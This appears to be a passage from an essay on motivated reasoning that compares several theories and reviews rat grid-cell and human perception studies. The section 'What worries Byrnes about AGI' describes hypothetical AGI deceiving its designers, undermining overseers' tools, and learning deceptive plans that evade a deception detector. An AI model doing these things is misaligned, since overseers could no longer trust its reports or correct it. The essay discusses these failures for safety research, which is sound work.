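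People can also think selectively when they aren't reading anything new. Byrnes treats the valence of a thought, as a rough approximation, as the sum of the valences of its parts. Suppose a person wants to open a coconut, and that goal has a valence of +3. They keep the goal in mind while they look for a method, so if searching for a rock has a valence of −1, the whole thought comes to +2 and they continue. Now suppose they have designed a widget and try to imagine how it might fail. The thought of failure has a valence of −3. Adding a neutral idea, such as checking the hinge, leaves the total at −3, so they tend to drop it. They end up with many ideas about how things could go well and few about how they could go badly. Organisations often give the job of finding problems to a "red team", whose members have a reason to want the plan to fail.

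Anxiety has the opposite effect. A parent whose child is late may imagine the child injured, arrested or murdered, even though these thoughts are unpleasant. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. Anxiety, like a bad itch, restricts which thoughts can come to mind, so when the parent drops one frightening thought, another on the same subject replaces it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because valence can account for a rosy belief and involuntary attention for a gloomy one. A fair test would need a measure of anxiety that doesn't depend on what the person ends up believing.

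Byrnes also expects less bias where mistakes quickly hurt the person who makes them. People rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, but a mistaken political belief seldom harms the believer directly.

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reviews how large such effects are in experiments. In one meta-analysis, people selected almost twice as much evidence for their own view as against it, with an odds ratio of 1.92. This ratio is close to the two-to-one selection in the headlines example, and would move a belief from 0.5 to 0.66 if people treated what they read as a fair sample. Biases in judging evidence shifted ratings by about 8 to 16 per cent, while biases in memory ranged from about 10 per cent to none, and were sometimes reversed. If judgement and memory each added another 10 per cent to the weight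 of favourable evidence, the belief would reach 0.70. Desire is only one cause of these biases, since people also discount sources they already distrust.

One of the experiments in that review counts against the simplest version of Byrnes's account, in which people avoid unwelcome thoughts. Taber and Lodge (2006) found that participants with the strongest views and most knowledge spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of that time to find fault. Byrnes's account can accommodate this if people enjoy refuting an opponent, but then whether they pursue a line of thought depends on where they expect it to end, not on how unpleasant it is to begin.

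Valence can also influence beliefs as information. Byrnes suggests that the world model treats valence as another sense, like sight or hunger, and groups things partly by how the person feels about them. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may be inclined to say that Scientology isn't a religion. This grouping is sometimes useful because good qualities often occur together. For example, a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres. A stop-gradient doesn't block this influence, because the information travels forward into the prediction. Blocking it would require something like Dreamer 4's attention mask, which keeps the task from influencing video predictions.

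### What worries Byrnes about AGI

*Reward Is Not Enough* describes a hypothetical AGI designed to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network plans the panel and another chooses what to say to the AGI's designers. If the same reward trains both, the AGI may choose words that advance the project instead of honest ones. Byrnes would therefore give the second part its own reward for clear and honest communication, but has no specific plan for doing so.

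Demski feared that an agent with separately trained parts might try to undo the separation. Byrnes answers that the agent might also approve of the separation. A person who could rewire their own brain would have good reason not to train their visual system to maximise pleasure, since they want to see accurately. The danger comes during what Byrnes calls the "Fraught Valley", a stage of training when the AGI can undermine its overseers' tools but doesn't yet understand and endorse the way they built it. Byrnes hopes to shorten this stage by making the tools harder to corrupt and by instilling good motivations earlier.

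A related problem can arise when designers base reward on a detector that reads the agent's thoughts. In a language model, training against a deception detector can change the model's internal representations until the detector no longer works. Byrnes argues that a brain-like design avoids the most direct form of this failure, because reward doesn't edit the beliefs that the detector reads. The failure can still happen indirectly, because if the agent happens to think of a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, reward will make it more likely to use that plan again.

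*Valence & Beliefs* concludes that AGI of this kind would probably be prone to motivated reasoning, though a sufficiently capable one would see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that correct for this bias, as careful people do. This is less reassuring where feedback is slow or rare. For example, an AGI that wants to carry out a plan may get little practice at judging whether such plans are safe.

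### Rival explanations of motivated reasoning

Alexander attributes wishful thinking to the brain's learning rule. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that the brain may handle some subjects, such as taxes and politics, partly in regions that learn from reward, because these subjects are so new in evolutionary terms. If those regions did all the processing, a person could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. If those regions did only 5 per cent of it, the person could still learn not to check. In this account reward changes some beliefs directly, whereas in Byrnes's it changes only what people look at and think about.

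Alexander collected several corrections from readers in a follow-up in Astral Codex Ten. One reader, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, argued that the brain learns how much things matter, whether they are good or bad, and uses the difference between good and bad only to choose actions. That would explain why people remember terrible events so well. The reader suggested flashing several emoji on a screen and following one of them with a shock, a sweet drink or a faint change in a background buzz. People should learn to pick out the emoji before the shock as reliably as the one before the drink, and often miss the one before the change in the buzz.

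This reader thinks bias arises when thoughts compete for attention according to their probability of being right multiplied by their value if right. For example, the thought that a favourite policy worked might have a 20 per cent chance of being right and a value of 10, so it scores 2. The thought that the policy failed might have an 80 per cent chance and a value of 1, so it scores 0.8 and gets less attention despite being more likely.

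Another reader pointed out that reinforcement learning compares actions within a given situation. If a lion is present, running away is better than staying, so an agent that reasons well gains by recognising the lion. On this view, people who leave tax letters unopened dislike the letters more than they value the contents. Alexander agreed this would be true of perfect reasoners, but said that while on a diet he had walked through a friend's kitchen looking only at the part of the counter least likely to have brownies on it.

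Byrnes added that part of the visual system, the inferotemporal cortex, seems to have a separate reward for noticing anything scary or exciting. Spotting a lion would be rewarded there, even though the lion is a threat. Alexander had distinguished brain regions that learn from reward from those that don't, but with these corrections the distinction is between kinds of reward.

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* attributes motivated reasoning to a conflict between an old, short-sighted planner and a newer, long-term one. In its example, a person playing the computer game Civilization at 10 p.m. knows they should go to bed, but then thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point. According to the essay, the short-sighted planner searches for any thought that will keep the pleasure going, including thoughts that will persuade the long-term planner, which evolved too recently for evolution to have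 fixed this flaw. Other animals mostly lack a long-term planner, so on this account they should show little motivated reasoning. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether a dog or a mouse ever reasons this way. Another commenter asked why gamblers overrate their lottery tickets, since false hope protects no immediate pleasure unless the hope itself is the pleasure.

Another comment on that essay attributes wishful thinking to the error that Levine described in control as inference, where an agent that assumes it will succeed also expects good luck. Suppose staying up brings an 80 per cent chance of being tired, and being rested is worth 2 more than being tired. Weighting each outcome's probability by e raised to its value cuts the believed chance of being tired to 35 per cent.

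*Backchaining causes wishful thinking* treats believing as a kind of action. A mind planning backward from a goal looks for an action that would achieve it, then for whatever would make that action possible. It needs only one workable route and need not search for everything that could go wrong, because failed actions usually become obvious quickly. The essay suggests that people reuse this method for beliefs, which rarely produce such quick feedback. They may accept each step of an argument because something plausible supports it, but if five independent steps each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 8 per cent. Planning forward from what the mind knows would avoid the bias, but would require searching through far too many possibilities.

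This account explains some errors that don't involve desire. In the Wason task, people choose cards to turn over to test a rule they have little reason to want to be true, such as "a vowel on one side means an odd number on the other". Across 228 experiments, 89 per cent of people turned over the vowel, but only about 25 per cent turned over the even number, which would refute the rule if it had a vowel on its other side. However, the account doesn't easily explain why people in Taber and Lodge's experiment searched hard for refutations of arguments they disliked.

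The best-known explanation for wishful thinking is that people persuade others more easily when they believe what they say, so evolution favoured self-serving beliefs. Alexander objects that this explains why the bias would be useful but not how genes could produce it. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, and a gene can't easily encode a tendency to spin political arguments. Reward learning could produce the bias without any such gene. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* adds that people deceive themselves when they are alone and make excuses when an apology would serve them better.

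| Account | What it predicts that the others do not | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of thoughts | bias shrinks when people learn to enjoy finding their own mistakes | needs a separate mechanism for anxious pessimism |
| Partly reinforceable regions | bias depends on which brain region handles a subject, even when people can't choose their evidence | Alexander doesn't identify the regions |
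| Short-term planner | bias is mostly human and protects an immediate pleasure | hopeful gamblers |
| Backward planning | bias grows with the length of an argument, even on neutral subjects | people work hard to refute unwelcome claims |
| Social persuasion | bias is strongest when there is someone to persuade | self-deception in private |

Several of these accounts could be true together. The social account is about why evolution might have kept the bias, while the others describe how a brain produces it. Only Alexander's account requires reward to train beliefs directly, so evidence that reward changes what the brain represents is relevant mainly to that account.

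### What reward does to maps and perception

Some of that evidence comes from grid cells, neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex. As a rat explores, each grid cell fires at several places that form a regular hexagonal pattern, and together the cells act as a map. Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, tested whether reward distorts this map. They implanted electrodes in four rats, which learned three new food locations every day on a board with small wells. Many of the places where cells fired moved toward the food, and the change was long-lasting. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), the places closest to the food moved the most. While the rats were learning, their brains seemed to switch back and forth between the old map and the new one.

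Butler and colleagues (2019), in *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, recorded from the same region in rats as they foraged freely and as they did a task that required remembering a place that reliably provided food. In the memory task, the map reorganised around the remembered place, and the researchers could decode a rat's position near it more accurately from the cells' activity. Simons Foundation's *Grid Cells Encode Both Meaning and Position* (2019) adds that cells for places reliably tied to food tended to fire more often.

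A map can be distorted without containing a false belief. Suppose ten cells mark evenly spaced points along a 100-centimetre track, and the brain estimates a rat's position as the point marked by the most active cell. The average error is 2.5 centimetres. If five of the cells move into the 20 centimetres around the food and the other five spread out over the rest of the track, the average error falls to 1 centimetre near the food and rises to 4 centimetres elsewhere. The new map is more accurate overall if the rat spends more than half its time near the food. This kind of distortion is reweighting, which uses a limited number of cells to give finer detail where it matters.

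It works only if the brain areas that read the map adjust to its changes. If a cell used to mark the 40-centimetre point and now fires at 45, an area that still relies on the old map will misplace the rat by 5 centimetres. Neither experiment tested for such mistakes. Butler and colleagues' improved decoding near the food is better evidence for finer detail than for false belief, although the researchers, unlike the rat, could fit their decoder to the new map. Boccara and colleagues' result fits either explanation. Repeating the experiments with a place where rats received a mild shock would help show whether the map adapts to desirable places or to important ones.

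Later research suggests that the effect depends on the task or the cells. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025) found no clear bias toward the goal in neuron firing in the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring areas. Brains may also be able to record where reward is without distorting the map. In *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, Gauthier and Tank (2018) had mice run through a virtual environment while the reward moved from place to place, and found a group of cells devoted to reward. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023) used brain scans to look for grid-like signals while people searched through abstract concepts, and reports that goals restructured these maps too. Finer or rougher detail near a goal is again enough to explain this restructuring.

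Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019) come closer to showing a false belief in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*. Participants in a brain scanner looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene. They earned money for correctly saying which was stronger, but they also had a financial reason to hope for one or the other. Accuracy still paid best, yet their answers were biased toward the one they hoped for. Activity also increased in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to that kind of picture.

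Leong and colleagues used a standard model of decisions to separate a bias in answering from a bias in seeing. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two limits, and the person then answers. Suppose the limits are 0 and 2, the evidence starts at 1, and the picture is ambiguous, so each answer is equally likely. A bias in answering shifts the starting point, and starting at 1.2 raises the chance of the hoped-for answer to 60 per cent. A bias in seeing adds a steady push to the evidence, and a push of 0.2 per unit of time also raises the chance to 60 per cent if the noise has a variance of 1 per unit. Their effects differ when the person waits for more evidence. If the limits are 0 and 4 and the unbiased starting point is 2, the head start of 0.2 gives 55 per cent and the steady push gives 69 per cent.

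The effect of the head start fades as evidence accumulates, like that of the fixed total bonus for predicting an open door. The push persists, like a bonus on every observation. Leong and colleagues found both kinds of bias. The head start correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and the push with activity in the visual cortex.

These participants made false judgements about what was in front of them, so finer detail doesn't explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show that reward had trained the visual cortex. A person who hopes for a face may look for eyes and a mouth, and this attention could strengthen the brain's response to the face in the picture. Byrnes's account allows for this effect. Supporting Alexander's account would require evidence that the bias remains when people can't direct their attention.

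### What a designer would have to isolate

A designer who wants an agent's beliefs to be independent of its goals would have to protect more than the world model's parameters. The policy also shouldn't choose evidence based on which answer it supports, drop a line of thought because of the conclusion it is leading to, or stop a search once it reaches a pleasant answer.

The agent can correct some of this bias if it records how it chose its evidence. If it skipped half the reports of a shut door, it could give double weight to the ones it read, which would bring its estimate back from 0.67 to 0.5. This correction fails if it skips every such report, because there are none left to weight. It would be safer for the agent to also read a random sample of reports. With 100 of them, the standard error would be 0.05, so the gap between 0.5 and 0.67 would be easy to detect. Dreamer 4 uses a similar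 safeguard when it trains its video predictions only on a uniform sample of recordings.

Thoughts are harder to sample at random, because nobody has a list of all the objections an agent could have considered. A designer could borrow from the brain and reward the part of the agent that directs attention whenever it finds something important, good or bad. The designer could also reward a separate process, like a red team, for finding flaws in the agent's plans. Alarms that the agent can't dismiss would work like anxiety, but the agent might dwell on unlikely disasters.

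Byrnes doubts that complete isolation is practical. *Valence & Beliefs* presents a choice between an AI that can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, and one that can't. The first can decide which questions are worth pursuing and what to read, but will be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. Byrnes thought the second, with GPT-4 as an example, would never do innovative science as well as people. That example is now dated, because language models that reason in writing before they answer direct some of their own thinking. The argument has held up better, since Howe and Carroll's experiments found motivated reasoning in a small model of that kind.

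A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* who designs control systems went further and argued that any mind that acts on the world must expect what it wants. The commenter wrote that a good temperature controller always predicts that the next temperature will be the target, because it adjusts the heat to reach it. Another commenter replied that the controller must first predict what different amounts of heat would do. If it predicted the target temperature for every amount, it would have no basis for choosing one. Expecting success after choosing an effective action is harmless, but the predictions used to choose that action must not be biased toward the desired outcome.

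A competent agent has to focus on questions that matter to its goals, since it can't investigate everything, but it doesn't have to favour one answer to those questions. An agent deciding between the door and the corridor should read about the door and ignore the carpet, and it can make that choice before it sees any headlines. When each thought suggests the next, it is harder for the agent to keep the answer it hopes for from influencing which questions it asks, because an agent that understands its subject can often guess what answer a question will lead to.
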